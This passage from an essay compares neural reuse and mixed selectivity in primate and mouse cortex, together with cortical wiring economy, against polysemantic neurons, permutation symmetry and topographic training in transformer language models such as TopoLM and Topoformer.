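|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B, B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With a threshold of 5, this readout solves the task. No readout can solve it from pure cells alone, however many there are. Their weighted total always has the form *c* + *px* + *qy*, so the totals for (A, A) and (B, B) add up to 2*c* + *p* + *q*, and so do the totals for (A, B) and (B, A). But the task requires the totals for (A, B) and (B, A) to be above the threshold and the other two to be below it, which is impossible if the sums are equal. A readout from linear mixed cells fails for the same reason.

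Four conditions can be divided in 16 ways into those that call for a response and those that don't. A linear readout of pure cells for the two variables can make 14 of these divisions, all except exclusive-or and its reverse. The nonlinear cell adds a dimension to the population's activity, which makes all 16 possible. The gap widens quickly as variables are added. With three two-valued variables, a linear readout can make 104 of the 256 divisions from pure and linear cells, and all 256 from a population with enough different nonlinear cells.

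The proof concerns a single linear readout, so it supports only limited conclusions about the brain. It requires some nonlinear mixing before the final readout, but a few suitable cells might be enough. Experiments would have to show whether the cortex has many such cells and whether animals depend on them.

Mattia Rigotti and co-workers took up both in 2013, with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. The team could decode each aspect of the task from the population even after removing individual cells' selectivity for that aspect, so the information was also present in the mixtures. The population's activity was high-dimensional, so a linear readout could have divided the conditions in many different ways. The dimensionality collapsed when the monkeys made errors. This links the mixing to performance, although a lapse of attention could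 have caused both the collapse and the error.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) describes a case in mice that is closer to the worked example. The mice navigated a maze in which the direction of the reward was the exclusive-or of a remembered cue and what they currently saw, so they had to combine the two. Some cells in the back part of the cortex each fired for a single combination of memory and sight. These cells formed an efficient code, in that relatively few of them were enough to represent the reward direction accurately. Disrupting visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas impaired the decisions, which shows that those areas mattered to the behaviour but not that the mixed cells were the reason.

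Linear mixing seems to be much less common. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022), a review, reports that researchers have found little of it. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) argues that nonlinear mixing can make a code more reliable under noise, so it may be useful even when no task calls for it.

But a network can have mixed selectivity without having acquired it for any purpose. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) used a reservoir, a model network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so only the readout learns. In 30 simulations, 99.9% of the reservoir's 1,000 units showed mixed selectivity. A cell's mixed selectivity is therefore weak evidence that the cell had one use and later gained another, since random wiring produces mixed units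 from the start.

### Counting the neurons that serve two tasks

Two experiments from one MIT laboratory counted shared neurons directly, with different results. Both used computer-generated images that blended gradually from one category into another. On each trial, a monkey saw an image for 0.6 seconds, remembered its category for one second, and judged whether a test image belonged to the same category.

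Cromer, Roy and Miller (2010), in *Representation of Multiple, Independent Categories in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, taught two monkeys to distinguish cats from dogs and sports cars from sedans, and mixed the two kinds of trial at random. They recorded 455 prefrontal neurons without selecting them in advance. Of these, 236 fired at different average rates for cats and dogs or for the two types of car, and 104 of those 236 (44%) did so for both pairs. These shared cells also distinguished the categories more strongly than the cells that responded to only one pair's difference, so they were not cells that had barely passed a statistical test.

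In the other experiment, both tasks used the same animal images. Roy, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2010), in *Prefrontal Cortex Activity during Flexible Categorization*, taught monkeys two groupings that cut across each other, and a coloured dot told the animal which one to apply. The monkeys took about six months to learn the first grouping and four to learn the second. Of 536 neurons, 206 were category-sensitive, and 49 of those (24%) were sensitive under both groupings. Eleven of the 49 were sensitive to one grouping while the monkey saw the image and to the other while it was remembering. Roy and colleagues left these out and described the remaining overlap, 7.1% of all the neurons, as about what chance would produce. They suggested that the cortex keeps competing categories in separate neurons to reduce interference.

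Some of the gap between 24% and 44% arises because more cells responded to each distinction in the animals-and-cars experiment. In the experiment with two groupings, 139 of 536 cells were sensitive to one grouping and 116 to the other. If the two sensitivities were independent, about 139 × 116 / 536 = 30 cells would have both. The actual count was 49, which is 1.6 times as many. In the experiment with animals and cars, independence would give about 167 × 173 / 455 = 63 cells, and the actual count was 104, again 1.6 times as many.

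Some of the gap remains when sharing is measured as an odds ratio. For animals and cars, a cell's odds of responding to one distinction were 5.2 times as high if it also responded to the other, compared with 2.7 times for the competing groupings. Conflict between tasks may well reduce sharing, but it did not clearly reduce it to chance. Overlap above chance is also not firm evidence that the cortex specifically recruits the same cells, because some cells fire more or give cleaner recordings and are therefore more likely to pass any test. Each experiment used two monkeys, and one monkey had taken part in both lines of training.

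In *Adaptive coding in the human brain*, Jackson and Woolgar (2018) looked for the same kind of sharing in people. Twenty-six volunteers in a scanner sorted spiky objects by the tilt of a spike and smooth objects by their breadth. For each task, a computer program ranked the voxels in each brain region by how much they helped to distinguish the two categories. The researchers then measured the overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings. It was 23.9% in the multiple-demand network, more than in a control analysis with shuffled labels. In the primary visual cortex, the overlap was not reliably above chance.

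Jackson and Woolgar suggest that 23.9% is perhaps comparable to the 24% from the monkeys. They describe the 24% and the 44% as shares of prefrontal neurons, but both are shares of category-sensitive neurons. As shares of all the neurons recorded, they are 9% and 23%.

| | Two kinds of object (people) | One image set, two groupings (monkeys) | Animals and cars (monkeys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Voxel | Neuron | Neuron |
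| Reported overlap | 23.9% | 24% | 44% |
| Overlap as a share of | The top tenth of voxels for one task | 206 category-sensitive neurons | 236 category-sensitive neurons |
| Overlap as a share of all units | 2.4% | 9% | 23% |
| Reported overlap expected if the tasks were independent | 10% | 13% | 23% |

The voxel and cell percentages measure different quantities. The top tenth of a ranking always contains a tenth of the voxels, however many carry information about the task. The monkey experiments counted cells that passed a significance test, so the count could rise or fall with the strength of the responses. A voxel can also be in the top tenth for both tasks because it contains a separate group of cells for each. Jackson and Woolgar acknowledge this but think it unlikely to explain all of the overlap, since the separate groups would have to be in the same voxels across several regions and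 many people.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Even if every neuron serves both tasks, the tasks can produce different patterns across voxels, so the top tenth of voxels for one task might not overlap with the top tenth for the other. Voxel reuse would then be 0% even though cell reuse was 100%.

Other recordings confirm that the amount of sharing varies. Awan, Mushiake and Matsuzaka (2023), in *Non-overlapping sets of neurons encode behavioral response determinants across different tasks*, recorded from part of the medial prefrontal cortex while monkeys performed two versions of a reaching task. Although the versions were very similar, separate sets of neurons encoded what determined the monkeys' responses in each. By contrast, *Single Neurons in M1 and Premotor Cortex Directly Reflect Behavioral Interference* (2012) shows example cells in the motor and premotor cortex that had changed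 as two tasks were learned. These cells fired more for the movement directions used in one task and for the target colours used in the other.

Some neurons therefore have more than one use, and this result is not an effect of averaging over neighbouring neurons. But the uses are similar, since judging cats and judging cars both involve looking at a picture, remembering its category and comparing it with another. Anderson's claim was about domains as different as vision, language and emotion, and these experiments have not shown that a typical neuron serves nine of them.

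### Whether neurons come in types

Recording from more of the brain helps with a different question, whether neurons divide into specialists and generalists at all. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups, had mice respond to striped patches that varied in contrast and position. *BrainWideBench* (2026), which uses the data to test models of neural activity, counts 688 probe insertions in 139 mice, covering 276 regions. The laboratory's own paper, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), reports activity related to the upcoming movement almost everywhere. Since the mice performed only one task, the map can show whether a cell responds to several parts of that task but not whether it serves several tasks.

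Lorenzo Posani and co-workers used this dataset to look for types of cortical neuron. If each neuron is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its responses to different variables, neurons of the same type should cluster together. The team rarely found clusters within individual regions, and only in primary sensory areas. Clusters did appear across the whole cortex, because regions differ. The 2022 review of single-neuron selectivity gives a similar picture, in which each cell mixes variables with its own weights and a highly selective cell may be at one end of a continuum.

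If responses form a continuum, the figures of 24% and 44% depend on where the significance test sets the cutoff for a shared cell. A stricter test on the same recordings would yield fewer shared cells, and longer recordings would probably yield more. The percentages are useful for comparing experiments that used the same test, but they don't measure the sizes of two naturally distinct groups of cells.

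Some neurons are nevertheless very specialised. In 2006, Doris Tsao and co-workers used scans to find a patch of a monkey's temporal lobe that responded to faces, and then recorded its cells. Of the cells that responded to pictures, 97% strongly preferred faces, which matched the specialisation suggested by the scans. Cromer and colleagues contrast their shared prefrontal cells with specialised cells in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. These cells respond to a single category, such as animals, or to one famous person. They suggest that specialised cells suit long-term memory and shared ones suit flexible behaviour.

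### Circuits small enough to identify every neuron

In some invertebrates, researchers can find the same neuron in different animals and follow it through several behaviours, whereas mammals have too many neurons for this. Kevin Briggman and William Kristan reviewed such invertebrate circuits in 2008. In the medicinal leech, for example, many neurons active during swimming are also active during crawling, although the animal does not do both at once.

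de Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, cite a more extreme case from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Some of its neurons take part in sensing or in movement, depending on what the animal is doing and on what other neurons are doing. Closer study can reduce the amount of reuse, as it did in Broca's area, but de Wit and Matheson argue that reuse doesn't disappear at any resolution.

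They also draw a conclusion that conflicts with stable working. If what a part does depends on its context, they argue, nobody can describe its computation without mentioning the context, and even the division of the brain into parts will change with the task. The roundworm does not settle this, because "sensory" and "motor" are names for uses, which Anderson expects to change. A neuron that adds up its inputs and passes on the total could serve both sensing and movement without its working changing. To refute stable working, an experimenter would have to show that the neuron turns the same inputs into different outputs in the two behaviours.

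### Patterns of activity shared between tasks

A population of neurons can also reuse a pattern of activity that no single neuron has on its own. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys on three tasks that shared parts. In the shape task, the monkeys judged an object's shape and looked towards the upper left or lower right. In the colour task, they judged its colour and looked towards the upper right or lower left. In the combined task, they judged colour but responded with the eye movements of the shape task. The researchers recorded 1,081 neurons in five brain regions, and in every region individual neurons responded to several variables.

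Because single cells had mixed responses, Tafazoli and colleagues looked for subspaces, each defined by one or more directions in the space of all the cells' firing rates. Suppose that seeing red instead of green changes the rates of two cells by +4 and +3 Hz, and that moving the eyes one way instead of the other changes them by −3 and +4 Hz. Both cells respond to both colour and movement, but a weighted sum of their rates can isolate colour, as with the two tilted feature directions in the first section. If we add 0.8 times the first rate to 0.6 times the second, the sum changes by 5 Hz with colour and does not change with movement.

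The same two cells could represent colour differently in another task. If red changed their rates by −3 and +4 Hz there, the old readout would no longer detect it, even though both cells still responded to colour. Two tasks can therefore reuse the same cells without reusing the same direction, and counting shared cells can't show whether the direction is shared. Tafazoli and colleagues checked this by training a computer program to read colour from the cells in one task and testing it in another.

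A program trained on activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex during the colour task could identify the colour category in the combined task, and vice versa. The two tasks required different eye movements, so the program had not simply learned to recognise a movement. This transfer was weaker and came later in three other regions. It was not significant in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, although the program could identify colour there within a single task. The direction of the eye movement transferred between tasks in all five regions.

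During the combined task, the shared colour signal appeared in the prefrontal cortex about 63 milliseconds before the shared movement signal. On individual trials, the strength of the colour signal predicted the movement signal that followed, but only along the diagonal the current task used. The monkeys received no cue when the task changed and had to infer the new task from their rewards. As they discovered that the combined task was in force, a program trained on the colour task went from reading colour correctly 64% of the time to 69% (guessing would give 50%). Information about shape, which was now irrelevant, became weaker.

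This is the best evidence so far for recombination, because the researchers read the same pattern of cell activity in two tasks, rather than joint activity between whole regions, and followed it into two different movements. But they designed the tasks to share parts, and the changes in decoding were modest. Nobody disrupted the colour signal to see whether performance on both tasks got worse.

*Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* (2026) reports recordings from eight frontal areas in monkeys that had learned to draw with a small set of strokes. The researchers looked for activity that identified a stroke despite differences in the movement, that represented strokes as distinct categories, and that recurred when the monkeys combined strokes. All three properties were strongest in the ventral premotor cortex. Some of the recorded units contained a few neurons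 rather than one, but that is still far fewer than a voxel contains.

The evidence for stable working is weaker, because a working is an operation and these experiments mostly measured what activity represents. In the prefrontal cortex, colour was represented the same way in two tasks, but elsewhere its representation changed between them. For single cells, the experiment with animals and cars gives a hint against stable working. The time at which a shared cell best distinguished cats from dogs was unrelated to the time at which it best distinguished the two kinds of car (a correlation of −0.08). If a cell performs one operation on all its inputs, these times might be expected to be related, although the inputs themselves could have arrived at different times.

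### Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity

A cell with mixed selectivity and a polysemantic neuron in a transformer both respond to more than one thing. Neuroscientists usually measure mixed selectivity by combining variables in every possible way, so they can estimate γ, the part of the response that belongs to the combination. But features in text often don't occur in every combination. For example, an artificial neuron might respond to chess notation and to bread recipes, which almost never appear in the same text. The condition in which *x* and *y* are both 1 is then missing, and the data fit any value of γ. The neuron is polysemantic, but nobody can tell whether its mixing is linear or nonlinear without constructing an unnatural input.

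Nonlinear mixing and superposition also have different benefits. Nonlinear mixing uses extra dimensions to represent a few variables, so that a readout can draw more distinctions between their combinations. Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. The reason the cortex needs nonlinear mixing therefore does not explain why a transformer has superposition.

Transformers can use nonlinear mixing too. A feedforward neuron can add *x* and *y*, subtract 1 and set negative results to zero. Its output is then 1 when both variables are 1 and 0 otherwise, which supplies the missing term *xy*. The proof about exclusive-or depends only on weighted sums and a threshold, so it also applies to a linear readout in a transformer. The proof doesn't show how many of a trained model's neurons mix variables nonlinearly.

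The neurons that distinguished both animals and cars are the closest to polysemantic ones, because no trial involved both sets, but the comparison depends on how the experimenter describes the task. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) found that cells examined across three visual tasks also carried information about which task was under way. If task identity counts as another variable, a cell used in two tasks is also a mixed cell within one larger task.

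Barez and colleagues' causal standard for polysemanticity is harder to meet. It requires that intervening on the neuron affects behaviour for both concepts. The experimenters who counted shared cells in monkeys recorded firing without altering it, so a cell that responded to both animals and cars may have helped the monkey judge only one of them.

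## Physical layout and the cost of wiring in brains

Recordings of single neurons gave only weak evidence for stable working, the claim that a part performs the same operation in each of its uses. Anderson argues for it from the layout of the brain. Connections between distant areas take more material and energy than short ones, yet some abilities depend on areas far apart. He infers that those areas must do something that nearer ones can't. Whether this reasoning applies to a transformer depends on whether connecting its distant parts also takes more resources.

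### What a connection costs

Neurons send signals along axons, thin fibres that can run from one end of the brain to the other. In *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, Wen and Chklovskii (2005) list the drawbacks of axons. An axon takes up space, needs energy for upkeep and signalling, has to find its target as the brain develops, and delays and sometimes weakens its signal. Each added axon also pushes neurons further apart, so the other axons have to be longer and their signals take more time.

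Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they also enlarge the brain. Suppose each of *N* neurons sends one axon of diameter *D* across a brain of width *L*. The brain's volume is roughly *L*³ and the axons' total volume is roughly *NLD*². If axons fill most of the brain, the two volumes are about equal, so *L* ≈ *D*√*N*. In axons with an insulating sheath of myelin, a signal travels at speed *BD*, where *B* is about 5 metres per second for each micrometre of diameter. The delay is *L*/(*BD*) ≈ √*N*/*B*, so it doesn't depend on axon diameter.

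For the roughly 10 billion neurons of the human neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, the signal delay is about 20 milliseconds. Wen and Chklovskii estimate that signals would take seconds if every neuron's fibres instead came close enough to every other neuron to form a connection. Only about 10,000 neurons could be wired this densely with delays of about a millisecond. These estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, but they explain why a large brain needs dense local wiring and few long connections.

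How much energy long connections use is less clear. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *Annual Research Review*, a survey of how brain networks develop. Levy and Calvert (2021) estimate that communication uses 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex, but communication includes short connections as well as long ones. Sending signals along myelinated axons uses less than 1% of the energy budget of white matter, the tissue that contains the long fibres, according to *Axonal energy metabolism, and the effects in aging and neurodegenerative diseases*. The main disadvantages of long connections are therefore probably the space they take up, the delay they add and the upkeep they need, rather than the energy used for signalling.

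### How close the cortex comes to the shortest wiring

If long connections are a disadvantage, connected areas should lie near one another. Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues tested this in *Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout* (2002) by comparing the real layout of cortical areas with alternatives that moved the areas but kept their connections. They lacked reliable lengths for the connections, so they counted how many connected areas did not share a border. They had first checked this substitute on the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose neurons form 11 clusters. None of the 39,916,800 possible arrangements of those clusters uses less wire than the real one, and the arrangements that did best on the border count were also among those that used the least wire.

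For the cat, Cherniak and colleagues drew three random samples of 100 billion arrangements each, and none scored better than the real cortex. Anderson describes this work as covering the cat's 57 areas, but the data were good enough for only 39, which have about 10⁴⁶ possible arrangements. If one arrangement in a trillion were better than the real one, there would be 10³⁴ better arrangements, yet the samples would probably have missed them all. A simple genetic algorithm, a search program modelled on natural selection, quickly found arrangements that scored better than the real one.

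Cherniak and colleagues point out that a perfect layout of all 57 areas could look imperfect when 18 of them are missing, because the best overall arrangement may not be the best for every subset of areas. In their data, larger groups of areas did rank better against their alternatives than smaller groups. *Connectivity optimization and the positioning of cortical areas* (2003) also found that the real arrangement needed less axon volume than the many alternatives it examined.

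Later researchers used actual positions in space and found more wasted wiring. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, studied 95 areas of the macaque cortex and 2,402 connections between them. A search program shortened the total wiring by 32% by moving areas around. A small area can't simply trade places with a large one, so they repeated the search with swaps only between areas whose sizes differed by no more than 5%, and the saving fell to 12.5%.

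Hayward, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, did the same for 280 people, dividing each brain into 82 regions. Rearranging the regions reduced wiring by 21.6% on average, or by 3.4% when only regions of similar volume could swap. The second figure suggests that the human layout is fairly efficient once region size is taken into account, though restricting the swaps also limits the reduction a search can find.

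A layout can beat nearly every random alternative and still be far from the best. Kaiser and Hilgetag used a scale on which 0 is the shortest wiring their program could find and 1 is the longest. Random arrangements of the macaque areas averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores follow a bell curve, a layout at 0.35 would beat all but about one in a hundred million random arrangements but would still be about a third of the way from the best to the worst. This is why the cortex looked almost perfect against random samples, while a directed search found layouts with shorter wiring.

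Some of the extra wire is useful, because a modest amount can make communication much faster. When Kaiser and Hilgetag left the areas in place but connected mainly neighbours, the total wire length fell by up to 90%, but a signal had to pass through more intermediate areas to cross the brain. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* found a similar trade-off in nervous systems and computer circuits, where minimising the wire also made the pattern of connections less complex. Budd and Kisvárday (2012), in *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, propose that brains balance material against delay at several scales, from the branches of one neuron to the tracts between areas.

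### Anderson's argument from scattered tasks

Anderson argues against the view that a small piece of cortex can perform almost any operation. If that view were right, he reasons, evolution could have saved wiring by building each new ability from neighbouring circuits. Abilities that evolved recently, such as language, instead use widely scattered areas. Something about local circuits must therefore be relatively fixed, so that a new ability has to use suitable circuits wherever they are. He suggests that this fixed property is each circuit's working.

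For example, suppose a task needs three circuits that are all connected to one another. Three neighbours 5 mm apart need 15 mm of wire, while three circuits 60 mm apart need 180 mm. If any circuit could do any job, the distant arrangement would waste 165 mm. A brain that saves wire would therefore use the distant circuits only if they offered something the neighbours lacked. If the length of wire didn't matter, we could infer nothing about what the circuits can do from which ones the brain used.

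The evidence that recently evolved abilities are more scattered comes from pooled scans like those Anderson used to count domains. Language was the most scattered of eight domains, followed by reasoning, memory, emotion, mental imagery, visual perception, action and attention. Only seven of the 28 pairs of domains differed significantly, and all seven included language or attention. The order also fits evolutionary age only loosely, because many animals have emotions and memory, yet both were more scattered than visual perception.

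Pooling experiments can also exaggerate scatter. Language experiments include reading, listening and speaking, so the domain as a whole may be scattered even if each task uses a compact set of areas. But some scatter remains in individual brains. The language network that Fedorenko and colleagues describe has areas in both the frontal and temporal lobes.

A bigger difficulty is that the circuits an ability uses might be far apart even if every circuit could perform any operation. Signals from the eyes and ears enter the cortex at different places, and commands to the mouth leave from another. An ability that needs all three must span the distance between them. The nearest circuits may also be in use for other tasks. Scatter may therefore reflect where a circuit's inputs come from rather than which operation it performs.

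In *Massive redeployment or distributed modularity?*, a commentary on Anderson's article, Toskos Dils and Flusberg (2010) object that he treats a circuit's working as fixed when its input may shape it. They cite experiments in which auditory cortex developed the orientation modules of visual cortex after signals from the retina were redirected into the auditory pathway. Anderson can partly answer this, because he claims only that circuits have biases that limit their uses "without extensive rewiring", and redirecting the optic fibres is extensive rewiring. But the experiments suggest that much of what looks like a fixed working could come from fixed connections.

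Anderson also has to explain why a brain that keeps its wiring short would use widely scattered areas for so many tasks. He replies that saving neural tissue also matters, and that reuse does this. A layout that is nearly optimal for the whole brain can also be poor for some groups of areas. He predicts that these will be the groups that support recently evolved abilities, since evolution has had less time to adjust their positions.

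In the cat and macaque, larger groups of areas tend to rank better, which supports the idea that an efficient whole can have less efficient parts. *Features of spatial and functional segregation and integration of the primate connectome* reports nearly the reverse. Some subsystems, such as the macaque frontal cortex, appeared to be optimally placed, while the whole network did not. The studies used different data and measures, so they do not settle the question. Reuse also does not need a perfect layout to be compatible with wiring economy, because brains evidently have extra wiring where it brings other benefits.

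However, a brain may maintain a long connection because it saves time or processing steps, so the connection is weaker evidence that the area at the far end performs a special operation. Anderson's argument makes it plausible that local circuits differ in ways that matter, but it does not establish that each one keeps a single working.

### Why position in a transformer layer means nothing

Even if this argument had no flaws, it would not apply to a standard transformer, because its neurons have no location that affects what they do. Leaving out the offsets, a feedforward layer adds *W*₂σ(*W*₁*h*) to the residual stream *h*, where σ is the nonlinear function. Each row of *W*₁ holds one neuron's input weights, and each column of *W*₂ holds one neuron's output vector.

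Let *P* be a permutation matrix, which puts the entries of a list in a new order, and let *P*′ be its transpose, which restores the old order. Then

*W*₂ σ(*W*₁*h*) = *W*₂*P*′ σ(*PW*₁*h*)

for every input *h*. The right-hand side describes a layer with its neurons in a different order. Because σ treats each entry separately, reordering the entries before applying it has the same effect as reordering them afterwards. *P*′ then undoes *P*.

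Two neurons are enough to check this. Suppose *h* = (3, 1) and σ sets negative values to zero. The first neuron has input weights (1, 1) and output vector (1, 0), and the second has input weights (1, −1) and output vector (2, 5). Their activations are 4 and 2, so the layer adds 4 × (1, 0) + 2 × (2, 5) = (8, 10) to the stream. If the neurons swap places, their activations and output vectors swap too, so the layer adds 2 × (2, 5) + 4 × (1, 0), which is again (8, 10). The same holds for any input, because the layer sums the neurons' contributions and the order of a sum does not matter. If the neurons have offsets, these move with them.

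A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Standard training doesn't favour any of them, since it draws each neuron's initial weights from the same distribution and updates them by a rule that doesn't depend on the neuron's place in the list. Each neuron in the layer has a weight for every entry in the stream, and every weight takes the same computation to use, one multiplication and one addition. Training often penalises large weights, but the penalty depends on their size and not on which neurons or entries they connect.

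Suppose that 20 neurons scattered through a layer all respond to French. An engineer could place them side by side without changing the model's output, so their scatter can't be evidence that training needed distant neurons for their special abilities. For the same reason, neighbouring neurons in a layer don't form a region as neighbouring cells in the cortex do. A thousand consecutive neurons are an arbitrary group, so their average activation would be a poor counterpart to a brain area's activity when counting how many uses an area has.

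### The order that remains

A transformer's components can't all change places, because its layers run in sequence. A component in layer 5, for example, can't use what layer 20 has computed at the same token position in the same pass. But reading from a distant earlier layer takes no extra wiring. Layer 30 reads the residual stream in the same way whether the information it needs came from layer 2 or layer 29, though the layers in between may have altered that information. So when a task's steps are spread over distant layers, the spread isn't evidence of fixed workings. The steps may be spread out only because one needs the result of another.

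Token positions also have an order, and moving a word can change the meaning of a sentence. Some transformers restrict attention to nearby tokens or give them more weight. But this distance is between positions in a text, and the same heads and neurons operate at every position.

Attention heads divide a layer's attention weights into groups. Each head uses its own weights to decide which tokens to draw on, so moving some of those weights to another head generally changes the result. Reordering whole heads within a layer does not, because the layer adds up their outputs. We can therefore study what a head does, but its position relative to other heads in the layer has no meaning. The entries of the residual stream are even less fixed, since in many designs we can rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to compensate.

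The chips that run a transformer have physical wires, and moving data across them takes a lot of energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. If a large layer is split across several chips, some neurons are physically closer together than others.

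But the engineers choose this placement, and they can change it after training. If they move a neuron's weights to another chip, the layer computes the same function, apart from tiny rounding differences when the additions happen in another order. Standard training optimizes text prediction without penalizing the distance between chips, so it doesn't favor placing neurons that work together on the same chip. The need to limit data movement influences which architectures engineers build, but it doesn't affect which neuron learns what within a given layer. Researchers can give a model an artificial layout and penalize distance within it, and Anderson's argument might then apply.

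For a standard transformer, this is a relevant difference under Bartha's test. The inference from scattered brain regions to stable working assumes that longer connections use more resources. This isn't true of connections in a standard transformer, so the inference does not carry over. The case for recombination is also weaker, because one of Anderson's arguments for it assumes stable working, though his evidence from patterns of joint activity does not depend on distance.

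Transformer components could still have stable workings. In a trivial sense they do, because a neuron's weights are fixed after training, so it applies the same formula to every input. Anderson's claim is stronger. A component with a stable working would do one describable thing in every task it serves, as his sorting procedure does. Testing this requires comparing the component's inputs and effects across those tasks.

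## Transformers trained with a spatial layout or with few connections

In a standard transformer, neurons have no spatial positions and training does not penalize the number of connections, but researchers can add either constraint and train the model again. Some have placed a language model's units on a grid and trained neighbours to respond alike. Others have removed nearly all of a model's connections. If neural reuse in the cortex depends on one of these constraints, adding it to a transformer should change how many things each component responds to.

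### A language model on a grid

*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) presents a topographic language model, in which nearby units respond to similar things. The model is a small transformer, and each of its attention and feedforward layers has its own 28-by-28 grid. The 784 units on a grid are the numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream, not the neurons inside a feedforward layer.

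During training, they measured how strongly the activations of pairs of units correlated over a batch of text. If *r*ₖ lists these correlations for layer *k*, and *d*ₖ lists the inverse of the distance between the units in each pair, the layer's spatial loss is

*SL*ₖ = ½ (1 − corr(*r*ₖ, *d*ₖ))

The loss is 0 if the correlations rise linearly with closeness, ½ if they are unrelated to it, and 1 if they fall linearly. To save computation, the researchers calculated the loss in five randomly chosen neighbourhoods at a time, each extending five units from its centre. Training therefore made neighbours similar but did not control how distant parts of a grid relate to each other.

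The model minimised the combined loss

ℓ = *TL* + Σ αₖ *SL*ₖ

where *TL* is the error in predicting the next token and αₖ sets the weight of the spatial loss. The researchers used 2.5 for every layer, because lower values produced too little topography and higher ones interfered with learning. They also shuffled the positions separately for each layer. Without the shuffling, the model reduced the spatial loss by passing the same pattern from one layer to the next.

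A control model had the same design and training as TopoLM, but with α set to zero. On text held back from training, TopoLM's prediction loss was 3.075 and the control's was 2.966, which means TopoLM gave the correct next token a probability about 10% lower on geometric average. TopoLM also scored lower on BLiMP (0.71 against 0.76), which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. It scored slightly higher on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (0.68 against 0.65).

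The spatial loss is meant as an easily computed substitute for wiring cost, but it does not penalize connections. Any unit can still affect any other, at any distance and through a weight of any size, so Anderson's inference from scattered brain areas to stable workings does not apply to TopoLM either.

The clusters themselves give a reason to doubt the inference. To find them, Rathi and colleagues used the localiser from brain scans, comparing responses to 160 sentences and 160 strings of nonwords. They found several clusters of language-selective units, and most of the clusters resembled one another in how they responded to sentences, word lists, nonsense sentences and nonwords. The language areas of the human brain also resemble one another in this respect, but unlike TopoLM's clusters, they respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words.

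Anderson takes scatter as a sign that distant circuits do different things. In TopoLM, scattered clusters had similar response profiles, probably because the spatial loss does not pull separate clusters together. Units with similar responses might still perform different operations, but their scatter is not evidence that they do.

### Scanning a model whose units are known

Rathi and colleagues also used the grid to simulate a brain scan. They treated neighbouring units as 1 mm apart and smoothed the activations with a bell-curve filter 2 mm wide. Only about 22% of each simulated voxel comes from the central unit, and the rest comes from its neighbours.

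They then compared responses to verbs and nouns. They measured clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random arrangement and approaches 1 when neighbours have nearly the same preference.

| | Single units | After the simulated scan |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Control model | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The control's units have no meaningful positions, but the filter alone was enough to make them look strongly clustered in the simulated scan. Simulated voxels that share an edge average many of the same units, so their values correlate at about 0.70 even if the units are unrelated. The correlation is about 0.50 for voxels that touch only at a corner. Each voxel has four neighbours of each kind, so a random arrangement should score about 0.60 after filtering, which is what the control scored.

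A map of real scans scored 0.96, but those scans are also blurred, and the map combined several people. The fair comparison is with TopoLM's filtered score of 0.81, rather than the 0.48 for its single units. The filter would also inflate a count of uses per voxel in the control, because 78% of each voxel's value comes from units unrelated to the one at its centre.

TopoLM's responses were partly clustered even before the filter smoothed them. Without smoothing, TopoLM scored 0.80 for concrete verbs and nouns and 0.23 for abstract ones, while the control scored 0.11 and 0.12. TopoLM's higher score for concrete words than for abstract ones is in line with an earlier brain-imaging experiment, which found separate responses to verbs and nouns only for concrete words.

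### Maps from local connections and from similar weights

Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, changed the connections themselves. An attention head computes how much one token should draw on another by multiplying the matching entries of two vectors, a query from the first token and a key from the second, and adding the results. In a Topoformer, the entries have positions on a grid, and the head multiplies each key entry by the sum of the query entries near it. *QMK*ᵀ therefore replaces *QK*ᵀ, where *M* contains a 1 for each pair of nearby positions and a 0 for every other pair. The researchers call this spatial querying.

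Their second change, spatial reweighting, keeps only the connections between nearby grid positions in the matrix that processes the head's output. They used one head per layer because several heads would have had no spatial order among themselves.

In a one-layer model that judged whether film reviews were positive, accuracy was 83% without these changes, 81% with spatial querying and 75% with both. The changes reduced performance less in a 16-layer model. Its maps separated sentences about animate things from those about inanimate things, and concrete sentences from abstract ones. Rathi and colleagues ran their own tests on this model and found clusters that distinguished sentences from nonwords, but none that distinguished verbs from nouns. The model was trained on much less text than TopoLM, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the method alone.

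In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) arranged a layer's feedforward neurons on a sheet and added a spatial loss, which falls as the sheet of input weights becomes more like a blurred copy of itself. This encourages neighbouring neurons to have similar weights, because blurring then changes the sheet little. The full loss is the ordinary training loss plus τ times the spatial loss, and raising τ gives a smoother map.

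| | TopoLM | Topoformer | TopoNets |
|---|---|---|---|
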